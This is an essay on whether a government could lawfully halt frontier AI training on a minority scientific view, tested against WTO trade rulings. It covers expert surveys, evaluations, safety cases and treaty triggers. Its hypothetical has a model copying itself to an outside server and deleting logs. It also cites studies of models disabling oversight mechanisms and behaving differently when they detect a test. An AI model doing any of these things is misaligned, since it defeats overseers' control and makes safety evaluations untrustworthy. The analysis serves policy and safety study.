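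The case for a halt depends heavily on whether AI systems will take over AI research and improve their successors faster than people can check them. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Twenty called automating AI research one of the most severe and urgent AI risks. But the academics were more sceptical of explosive progress than the company researchers were.

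*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) shows that forecasts of this acceleration also vary. In August 2025, experts and people with strong forecasting records gave an 8 to 20 per cent chance that effective compute, which counts better algorithms as well as more computing power, would be growing three times as fast by 2029. In May 2026, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a 60 per cent chance that by the end of 2028 an AI system could build its own successor without human help. The forecasts concern different milestones, so they do not strictly contradict each other.

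The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of AI experts. The median panellist expects much less progress than the heads of the AI companies do. Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees* contrasts the panel with Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who had predicted systems better than almost all humans at almost everything by 2026 or 2027. In 2025 the average panellist gave a 23 per cent chance of rapid progress by 2030, a scenario in which AI does years of research in days or weeks. A critic questioned the institute's wording of the question, and the forecast predates the models of 2026.

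Newer but weaker evidence suggests shorter timelines. Cybernews, a technology news site, surveyed 103 AI researchers online between 1 and 9 October 2026. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 22 per cent thought artificial general intelligence (AGI) already existed and another 44 per cent expected it within five years. Cybernews defined AGI as a system that can handle a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, which is less demanding than AI Impacts' standard. Thirty per cent found it very plausible that a self-improving system could pose a major risk to humanity within five years, 33 per cent found it somewhat plausible, and 8 per cent found it not at all plausible.

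### The sceptics' case

LeCun, who shared computing's Turing Award with Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, argues that today's language models cannot reach human-level intelligence however large they become. They learn mainly from text, and he thinks they lack the understanding of the physical world that people and animals use to plan. He expects different designs to succeed eventually, and thinks engineers will make those systems safe during development, much as they did with aircraft. If he is right, a halt on large training runs would stop useful work on systems that would not become dangerous in the way the halt's supporters fear.

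Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, also doubts that larger language models will lead to general intelligence, because they still make basic reasoning errors. But he signed a 2023 open letter calling for a pause in training. He worries about companies giving unreliable systems too much to do, a danger that does not depend on superintelligence. So someone can reject the claim about timing and still support a pause.

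The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI is a "normal technology". They expect it to change the economy over decades, because organisations are slow to adopt new tools. They think this will give societies time to adapt. They oppose restricting who may build powerful models because they think it would concentrate power in a few hands. They would rather make society better able to withstand accidents and attacks.

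Other critics suspect a commercial motive. In March 2025, many researchers regarded company leaders' talk of imminent superhuman AI as marketing spin, according to The Star's *Firms and researchers at odds over superhuman AI* (2025). The suspicion has some basis. Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind encourages people to be wary of what she says because an AI company pays her. But a commercial motive is a weaker explanation for warnings from people who gave up their jobs to issue them, such as Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026.

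Progress since then has made it harder to argue that current methods are about to stall. In April 2026, Anthropic's model Mythos Preview made better AI research decisions than human researchers 64 per cent of the time, up from 50 per cent for the company's 2025 models. Anthropic reported these results itself, and they do not show that the same methods will lead to superintelligence.

Sceptics are also more common than the warnings suggest. In the Cybernews survey, 52 per cent thought AGI would require a fundamental breakthrough, and only 19 per cent were confident that current methods were enough. But not all of those who thought a breakthrough was necessary expected a long wait. Since 66 per cent thought AGI already existed or would arrive within five years, at least 18 per cent must have held both views.

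### Support for slowing and for stopping

AI Impacts asked researchers in 2024 which global pace of AI development over the next five years would make them most optimistic. The answers split almost evenly: 34 per cent chose a faster pace, 29 per cent the current one and 34 per cent a slower one. Support for a "much slower" pace had risen from 5 to 9 per cent since the previous round. No option had a majority, so slowing down was a minority preference, but so was keeping the current pace. The question did not mention laws, and a researcher who would like slower progress may still oppose a government order to stop.

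A larger survey, reported by Tech Brew (2025), asked about pace differently. Four in ten researchers thought nobody should develop AI as quickly as possible, while 29 per cent favoured doing so. AI Impacts describes a similar 2025 survey of AI researchers, by O'Donovan and colleagues, as 53 per cent larger than its own 2023 survey but with a response rate of only 4 per cent. Opposing maximum speed is also a much weaker position than supporting a halt.

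In the October 2026 Cybernews survey, almost 40 per cent wanted developers to slow down work on the most advanced systems. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports, apparently from the same survey, that more than half favoured slowing or stopping this work. Together these figures would mean that a little over a tenth wanted it stopped. Even if the 103 respondents were a perfectly random sample, the margin of error would be about ten percentage points, so the survey cannot show whether slowing and stopping together have majority support. Support for stopping alone is too far below half for that margin to explain the difference.

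Experts who are concerned about risk do not necessarily support a halt. Nearly half of the Cybernews respondents expected AI to have a good long-term effect on humanity. In the Delphi study, experts thought practical safeguards would reduce the number of risks with more than a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe from 18 to five. Someone who accepts that forecast may prefer the safeguards to a halt. Some of the researchers Field and colleagues interviewed thought certain remedies could be worse than the problem.

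One survey, the Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026), did ask national security experts to compare the risk of an AI-caused catastrophe with the risk they would accept to keep pursuing global AI leadership. A majority put the risk at or above that level. The respondents included former senior officials and retired military officers, so the result is weak evidence of scientific opinion. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, supported the survey.

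The American public appears more willing than AI researchers to pause. In a September 2026 poll of 2,100 adults, 48 per cent wanted to pause the development of advanced AI and 31 per cent wanted to continue, according to Kommersant's *Politico*. Such a poll is relevant to how much risk the public will accept, but it cannot establish a scientific risk.

### What the joint statements ask for

Well-known scientists have signed several warnings about AI that call for different things. The 2023 letter that Marcus signed called for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. Two months later, the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Extinction Risk* called only for reducing the risk of extinction from AI to be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. A scientist could therefore sign the statement while favouring better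 safety research and opposing any pause.

In October 2025 Hinton and Bengio signed a Future of Life Institute statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific consensus that developers could build it safely. Consensus usually has a different role in a trade dispute, where exporters expect a government to show evidence of danger before it bans a product. The statement did not ask for an end to all AI training, so a law based on it would have to specify which training runs might produce superintelligence.

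Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the AI Futures Project, a non-profit research group, proposed in July 2026 to delay superintelligence until 2040 by slowing research. In September, Hinton, Bengio, Clark and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, joined others in a paper on the possibility of an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems that do AI research improve faster and faster. Clark and Pachocki work for companies that train frontier models, so some people inside the industry share the concern. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that Pachocki also wrote that no company had solved safety well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer. His argument supports slowing down, but he did not say that all training should stop.

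Bengio chairs the International AI Safety Report, which summarises research on AI risks for governments. The 2026 edition draws on the work of more than 100 experts and reports wide disagreement about how likely a loss of control is. It makes no policy recommendations, so a government could cite it as evidence that a risk exists but not as support for a halt.

None of these documents can show how many experts hold a view. A letter lists its signatories, but nobody knows how many others read it and declined to sign. Its value to a government depends on who signed it and what research they can point to.

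### Whose opinion counts

The answer can depend on which scientific community one asks, as with the toxicologists and epidemiologists who disagreed about the grapes. Researchers at AI companies see the newest systems first, but they have careers and money at stake. Academics are more independent and more sceptical of explosive progress. Safety researchers have studied the danger most closely, though many chose the field because they were already worried. The surveys with the best methods cover researchers who publish at the main AI conferences, the closest available proxy for the whole field.

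| Claim | Best evidence | Is it a minority view? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI could cause a catastrophe | Median estimate of 10 per cent in the 2024 AI Impacts survey | No |
| The chance is more than negligible | 51 per cent of respondents put it at 10 per cent or more | Probably not, unless worried researchers were much more likely to reply |
| Dangerous capabilities are near | Forecasts range from a few years to many decades | Unclear, because the answer depends on the capability and on who is asked |
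| Training should stop | 9 per cent preferred a "much slower" pace in 2024, and apparently a little over a tenth wanted a stop in October 2026 | Yes |

The evidence on stopping is the thinnest of the four. The 2024 survey predates the attack on Hugging Face and the warnings of September 2026, and the October survey is small. Neither asked a large, representative sample of AI researchers whether governments should order a halt to frontier training.

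## Would a halt based on a reputable minority pass the test?

On today's evidence, a government that halted AI training because of a reputable minority view would probably lose if it defended the halt as a permanent measure. It would have a better chance if it kept the halt short and defended it as provisional.

Suppose a government laboratory tests a new AI model in a replica of a company's computer network and asks it to do routine maintenance. In 9 of 60 attempts, the model copies its own files to an outside server and deletes the log entries of the copying. A respected group of twelve researchers studies the results and reports that a model trained with ten times as much computation could permanently escape human control. Most experts who answer a survey reject that conclusion, but the government accepts it. It suspends all training runs above 10²⁷ operations for twelve months and bans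 any model trained abroad above that limit during the suspension.

The limit is high compared with the thresholds in existing law. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (2026) gives these as 10²⁵ operations in the EU's AI Act and 10²⁶ in California's frontier AI law.

A country whose companies export such models complains. The SPS Agreement does not cover AI, so assume that both countries have signed a treaty that applies its rules to AI. Under the 2008 test, the panel has four tasks:

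1. Identify the scientific basis of the halt.
2. Verify that this basis comes from a qualified and respected source and is rigorous enough to count as reputable science.
3. Check that the government's reasoning is objective and coherent, and that the evidence supports its conclusions.
4. Decide whether those conclusions sufficiently warrant the halt.

### What is the scientific basis?

The government would pass the first step if it relied on the laboratory's test and the group's report. It would fail if it had only an open letter or a survey, because these record what people think about a risk but do not assess it.

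The exporter will gain little by pointing to the survey in which most experts reject the group's conclusion. The 2008 WTO ruling called it "too rigid" to automatically give more weight to the majority of a panel's experts, and the same should hold for a survey. But the group cannot ignore its critics' evidence, and its report should explain why it disagrees with them.

### Does AI risk research count as rigorous?

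The twelve researchers have the right credentials. A panel would find it harder to judge whether their work is rigorous, because it must apply the standards of the relevant scientific community, and AI risk researchers have not settled on any. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) describes a "notable lack of stable scientific consensus" in the field.

If the field has no standards of its own, the exporter could argue that no work can meet them, and the government could reply that no work can fail them either. A panel would do better to apply standards that scientists in most fields share, such as control conditions and enough disclosure for others to repeat the work. AI researchers already expect this of one another. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* applies these standards to any published claim about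 the safety or controllability of an advanced model that is likely to inform public policy, which would include the group's report.

#### Capability evaluations

A capability evaluation tests what a model can do, as the laboratory did in its replica network. Mougan, Morlock and colleagues (2026) offer the nearest thing to an official standard in *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations*, since the article came out of workshops held by the European Commission's AI Office. They ask whether an evaluation is realistic, can detect changes in performance, is closely tied to the risk in question, and follows the science of measurement.

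The laboratory's test could meet all four criteria only if the staff ruled out innocent explanations. Routine maintenance often includes making backups and clearing old logs. The staff should therefore repeat the test with a task that calls for neither, and check whether the wording of their instructions prompted the copying.

Research on ape language shows what happens without such checks. In the 1970s, several researchers believed they had taught apes to use sign language. One of them, Herb Terrace, then analysed recordings of his chimpanzee Nim and found that the trainers had been unconsciously prompting the signs. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) recounts this history and argues that studies of "scheming", in which an AI system covertly pursues goals its developers did not intend, have the same weaknesses. The paper says that many of these studies rely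 on anecdotes and lack proper controls, so they cannot support strong claims either way. Summerfield and colleagues, who work at the UK's AI Security Institute, want better methods because they take the danger seriously.

Even a flawless evaluation is only part of a risk assessment because, as Ziosi and colleagues point out, evaluations measure what a model can do and cannot determine risk on their own. Results can also change with small differences in the prompt. Evaluators may underestimate a model's abilities if they give it fewer attempts or worse tools than its later users will have.

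#### Incident reports

Reports of real incidents avoid the artificial conditions of a laboratory. *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026) draws on more than 183,000 posts from X that contained transcripts of conversations with AI systems. It identifies 698 incidents related to scheming between October 2025 and March 2026, none of them catastrophic. The monthly number of incidents rose 4.9-fold over the period, while posts discussing scheming rose only 1.7-fold, so increased discussion does not explain the whole increase.

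Such a collection can establish that a behaviour occurs outside the laboratory, but not how common it is, because nobody knows how many conversations went unposted. Growing use of AI agents may also explain some of the rise. Databases that rely on news stories are biased towards the dramatic cases journalists prefer. A panel should accept incident reports as supporting evidence, but the group could not base its forecast about larger models on them.

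#### Structured forecasts

Risk modellers use expert judgement to turn a test score into an estimate of harm. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) sets out a procedure with precedents in the nuclear industry. Experts make their estimates alone, discuss them together and then estimate again, and the modellers combine the second set. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) applies this procedure to cyberattacks. For every quantity, each expert gives a best guess, the highest and lowest plausible values, a level of confidence and their reasons. One model of ransomware attacks required each expert to give 50 sets of estimates.

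Written reasons would help the government a great deal. Australia lost its apple dispute partly because its assessors had not explained their expert judgements. But the cybersecurity study used only nine experts, chosen for convenience. If the group's twelve members questioned only one another, the exporter could fairly say that the procedure had put numbers on a view they already held. The group should also question experts who disagree with it and publish their estimates alongside its own.

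#### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. Britain's nuclear industry adopted the method in 1965, and several AI developers now include it in their safety policies. Feakins, Habli and Morgan object in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) that AI safety cases depart from established practice. Engineers start a safety case before they design a system and keep building it throughout the system's life, while AI researchers mostly write one just before a finished model goes into use.

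A developer's failure to make a convincing case that its next model will be safe also does not show that the model is dangerous. Under the 1998 hormones ruling, that failure would count as theoretical uncertainty, which cannot support a ban. The government needs an argument that the model is dangerous, which engineers call a risk case. Feakins and colleagues report that authorities such as the UK's Ministry of Defence have reviewed and rejected risk cases. A failed safety case is more useful if reviewers can identify what went wrong, such as a monitoring system that missed the copied files.

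None of these methods would be enough alone. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (2026) recommends looking for agreement between several kinds of evidence, and a panel could reasonably expect the same. The group would fail on rigour if it offered only striking transcripts and its members' reputations, but it would probably pass if it combined a controlled evaluation with a documented forecast and published enough for others to check both.

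### Do studies of misbehaving models address these training runs?

The European Communities lost in 1998 because their studies showed that hormones can cause cancer but did not examine residues in meat. A government that halted AI training would have the same problem if it relied on the general literature about misbehaving models. Summerfield and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers told a model to achieve its goal at all costs, then let it discover that its developers wanted something else. Some models disabled an oversight mechanism. The experiment shows that a model can do this under pressure, but it does not address a training run of 10²⁷ operations.

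The Appellate Body repeated the demand for specificity in its 2008 ruling, quoting an earlier explanation that the "risk of cancer" means nothing in itself, while the "risk of cancer from smoking cigarettes" is meaningful. The government must therefore name the harm and its cause, for instance that a model above the limit could copy itself out of its developer's network before release and keep running elsewhere.

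Nobody can test such a model yet, because none exists. But the government only has to show that the harm could arise, and the 2008 ruling lets it use indirect evidence. For example, a government can test a possibly toxic substance on animals and extrapolate to people, since feeding it to people would be unethical.

The government's equivalent of an animal experiment is to test smaller models. Suppose the laboratory finds that models trained with 10²⁴ operations copy their files in 1 of 60 attempts, those trained with 10²⁵ in 4 of 60, and those trained with 10²⁶ in 9 of 60. This is evidence about the effect of scale, and so about the larger runs the government has stopped. The exporter will answer that newer models also have different training data and tools, which may explain the trend. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* notes that training computation is an input, not a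 measure of capability. To meet the objection, the laboratory would have to compare models that differ only in the computation used to train them.

The government must also explain why it stopped training when it could have banned only the use of finished models. It could argue that a model might escape while its developer is testing it, or that thieves might steal it. The treaty lets a government consider carelessness and misuse if it assesses the risks they pose. The European Communities had done so for hormones by 2008. One study simulated what happens when farmers ignore good practice, and the European Communities' scientists concluded that misuse could raise residues from twofold to several hundredfold. The Appellate Body held that the panel had been wrong to dismiss this evidence. The AI laboratory could similarly leave its replica network with a security fault of a kind that developers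 really make, and measure how often the model escapes.

General evidence cannot replace such work. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) notes that a provider's evidence of general capability does not show whether the test conditions hold in a customer's own setting. A panel would similarly doubt whether a study applied to a developer's training cluster if it was conducted under very different conditions. At present, specificity is probably the requirement most likely to defeat a halt.

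### Does the evidence support the group's conclusion?

The laboratory saw a model copy files in a replica network, and the group concluded that a larger model could permanently escape human control. Several steps lie between the observation and the conclusion. Suppose the group estimates a 50 per cent chance that a larger model would copy itself out of a real network, a 20 per cent chance that the copy would then find enough computing power to run, a 30 per cent chance that it would avoid detection, and a 10 per cent chance that nobody could ever shut it down. Multiplying these estimates gives a 0.3 per cent chance of permanent escape.

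The test supports only the first estimate. The other three are based only on the group's judgement, and errors in them would compound, as in Australia's apple assessment. The government's best defence is that the treaty sets no minimum size of risk. The group could give a wide range for each step, explain it, and still report a risk that the government refuses to tolerate.

Most surveyed experts think the group is wrong, but they may be making a different assumption. In the hormones dispute, the European side assumed that oestradiol had no safe dose, and the United States and Canada assumed that it had one. Dr Cogliano, one of the panel's experts, said that the evidence had demonstrated neither. The Appellate Body held that the panel should have considered whether his testimony gave the European position some scientific support. AI researchers likewise have to assume something about models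 larger than any they have tested. The group assumes that the trend will continue, and its critics may assume that safeguards will improve as fast as the models do. If a panel's experts agree that both assumptions are unproven, the group's reasoning can pass the test even though most of those experts think it is probably wrong.

### Does the conclusion warrant this halt?

The last step is easier because the halt need only be rationally related to the assessment. The government chooses how much risk to accept, so the panel should not ask how many experts favour stopping.

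The computation limit is crude, because it would stop a very large weather model that cannot copy anything and allow a smaller but more dangerous model. It still passes the test if the group's own evidence links the danger to scale. The government would have more difficulty defending a limit of 10²⁵ operations, because the laboratory has already tested models of that size and the group's warning concerns larger ones.

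The government also has to explain why the halt lasts twelve months. If the group thinks developers need a year to build and test better containment, the length follows from the assessment. If nobody can say what will be different afterwards, the government will find it hard to defend the halt as a response to this risk, though it might justify it as time to find out more.

### The provisional route

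The government can use Article 5.7 only if there is a specific gap in the evidence and some sign of danger. Uncertainty about future models is not enough, because every new technology has an uncertain future.

The strongest argument is that the tests themselves may be unreliable. Shaffer Shane and colleagues note that models may behave differently when they detect a test, which they list as a weakness of laboratory research. Suppose the group shows that the newest models copy files far less often when the replica network contains obvious signs of being artificial. Earlier evaluations that found models safe may then have measured only how they behave under observation. This resembles the chemist's discovery that earlier studies of the grape fungicide had used an inadequate instrument. The group would have given a reason to distrust the results the majority relies on, though it would not have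 shown how dangerous larger models are.

If models behave better when they detect a test, a reassuring result may be misleading, but this effect would not explain an alarming one. The government could give this answer if the exporter argued that it cannot distrust reassuring tests and still rely on the alarming one. The alarming test could still be wrong for other reasons, such as an artificial scenario that encouraged the behaviour, so the government needs the same controls as before, but not the full chain of estimates.

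The government must then look for the missing evidence. It should publish its research questions, which might include:

- whether existing models still copy their files when nothing in the network suggests a test
- how the behaviour changes between models that differ only in training computation
- whether outside inspectors with full access to a model can find abilities that ordinary tests miss
- which security measures stop a model from leaving a real training cluster

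Developers hold much of the evidence. Ziosi and colleagues say that outside testers often lack the access they need, and that tests showing only a model's outputs are not enough for a rigorous safety assessment. The government should therefore order developers to give its researchers access while the halt lasts. If it relies on developers to volunteer the evidence, a panel may doubt that the government is making its best efforts.

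The government must also review the halt within a reasonable period. The treaty doesn't specify a number of months, but a panel would probably expect an earlier review than for a measure against a fruit pest, because AI changes fast. The government could easily defend a review after six months, with power to end the halt early, but not automatic renewal after twelve.

### A halt may prevent the research that would end it

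The exporter's most serious objection to the provisional route is that the halt keeps the evidence insufficient. Nobody can find out whether a model trained with more than 10²⁷ operations is dangerous if training one is banned. The government could then cite the lack of evidence, which its own halt caused, to extend the halt indefinitely.

One reply is that most of the listed research does not require a larger model. Researchers can study existing models and train new ones below the limit. They would also have more computing power for this work, because developers could not use it for large runs. But developers might use it for other products, so the government may have to fund or require the safety research.

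Another argument is that a government need not create a danger to study it. The hormones ruling, for example, did not require tests on people. But toxicologists have long experience extrapolating from animals to people, while AI researchers have much less experience predicting how larger models will behave. Some abilities might appear only above the limit, in which case studies of smaller models might never settle the matter.

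The government could make an exception by licensing one run above the limit in a secure facility, with inspectors present and no internet connection, and requiring the developer to stop for tests at fixed intervals. This would answer the objection if the danger came mainly from careless handling or public release. It would not satisfy someone who believes that no facility could contain the model. That person would have to explain what evidence could end the halt without such a run.

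The objection is therefore weak against a twelve-month halt with a funded research programme, since a government does not have to guarantee that its research will succeed. It becomes much stronger each time the government asks for an extension, especially if the remaining gaps concern only models that it won't let anyone build. Some exception for research would then be hard to avoid.

### Similar risks and milder measures

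A halt supported by good science can still break the treaty's other rules, such as Article 5.5 on consistency between similar risks. Suppose a company the government favours finished a training run just above the limit a week before the halt, and can keep selling the model while foreign competitors must wait. The government would have to explain why that model is safer than the ones its competitors want to train. Exempting its own military laboratories would raise a similar question if they trained comparable models, although the exporter would still have to show discrimination or a disguised restriction on trade.

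It would be harder to compare the halt with the government's treatment of other dangers, such as laboratories that study pandemic viruses. AI training and virus research might both kill very many people, but the government could point to decades of experience with containing viruses. The comparison would count more against the government if it had accepted a higher estimated risk of the same catastrophe from virus research without giving a reason.

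Under Article 5.6, the exporter might propose independent audits as a milder measure. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) advocates audits in which outsiders with deep access to confidential information examine a developer's systems and verify its safety claims. The exporter might instead propose that developers keep training but pause at fixed points for evaluation. Mougan and colleagues describe a similar sequence for testing models, in which evaluators begin with tests that need few resources and move to demanding ones only if the results are worrying or unclear.

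Stopping at fixed points is probably the strongest alternative, because it lets harmless runs continue. Whether it protects equally well depends on how well the tests detect danger. If the government has shown that models can behave differently under test, it can argue that a dangerous model might pass every checkpoint. The evidence that made the provisional route available would then also help the government argue against the milder measure. Audits are also limited, according to Ziosi and colleagues, because few organisations have the expertise to do them and developers often choose and pay their own auditors.

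If the government instead says its tests are reliable enough to prove the danger, it will struggle to explain why developers cannot use the same tests to decide when to stop. If it makes both arguments, the panel will probably notice this problem.

### A right to act and a duty to act

Even if the halt passed the test, a ruling in its favor would not require any other country to stop training. Under the 2008 ruling, governments have the right to take health measures but "are not required to do so". A government could therefore read the same minority report and accept the risk without breaking WTO rules.

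For food, the right to take precautionary measures is usually enough. A country that bans hormone-treated beef protects its own consumers even if everyone else keeps eating it. A country that halts AI training gets much less protection, because a model trained elsewhere could attack its computers or escape across its borders. It can exclude foreign models from its market, but that does not stop anyone from building them. People who fear a global catastrophe therefore often want a trigger, a treaty rule that obliges every member country to stop when there is a warning.

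If the minority is wrong under the WTO rule, one country loses the benefit of a safe product and its trading partners lose some sales, whereas a mistaken trigger would halt everyone's AI training. False alarms also become more frequent when any reputable group can raise one. Suppose there are 30 such groups, each with a 3 per cent chance of raising a false alarm in a given year. If they work independently, the chance of at least one false alarm that year is about 60 per cent. If the treaty requires two groups to raise the alarm, the chance of a false halt falls to about 23 per cent, and with three it is about 6 per cent. Real groups read the same papers and share assumptions, so requiring several would help less than these figures suggest.

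### How a treaty could use the test

A treaty that only protected countries willing to act could follow the WTO rule closely:

> A Party may suspend training runs above the agreed limit on the basis of a scientific opinion from a qualified and respected source, even if most of the relevant scientific community does not share that opinion.

This clause would protect the government in the constructed case from a trade complaint, provided that the rest of the treaty repeated the requirements on reasoning and milder measures. A trigger needs more detail, because it binds countries that disagree:

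> The Parties shall suspend training runs above the agreed limit if the Scientific Committee finds that at least two independent, qualified and respected sources have shown by rigorous methods that such runs could cause an irreversible loss of human control. The Committee shall not reject their opinion merely because most of the relevant scientific community does not share it. The suspension ends after 90 days unless two thirds of the Parties vote to extend it.

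Countries that would not accept a trigger might still agree that when one of them halts training, the others will publish a reply to its scientific case and refuse to host the runs it has stopped. The others could continue their own training, but they could not ignore the warning or profit from it by attracting the affected companies.

The case for the trigger is that agreement among most scientists may come too late to prevent a loss of control, which could be permanent. The test also lets governments act on a warning without having to accept every warning, since the sources must show their methods and the Committee can reject poor work.

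The main argument against the trigger is that a scientific opinion cannot settle how much risk to accept. The WTO rule works partly because each government chooses its own level of protection and bears much of the consequences. A trigger would impose one level on every country. A country that hopes AI will cure diseases might accept a risk that its neighbour finds intolerable, and neither would be making a scientific mistake. The word "could" in the draft leaves the level open, since it covers both a one-in-ten chance and a one-in-a-billion chance. Before signing, the countries would have to agree on a figure, or on a description precise enough for the Committee to apply.

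The choice of Committee members would also matter more than at the WTO, where a bad appointment affects one dispute. Countries whose companies had fallen behind would have reason to fund alarming research and nominate people who believed it, and leading countries would have reason to do the same with reassuring research. Because the field's standards are unsettled, it would be hard to show that either group had acted improperly.

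The 90-day limit and the vote reduce the harm from a false alarm, and they let governments decide on longer halts after weighing the risk against what they would give up. But 90 days is short for the research a halt is supposed to allow, so the countries might have to vote on an extension with little more evidence than they had at the start.
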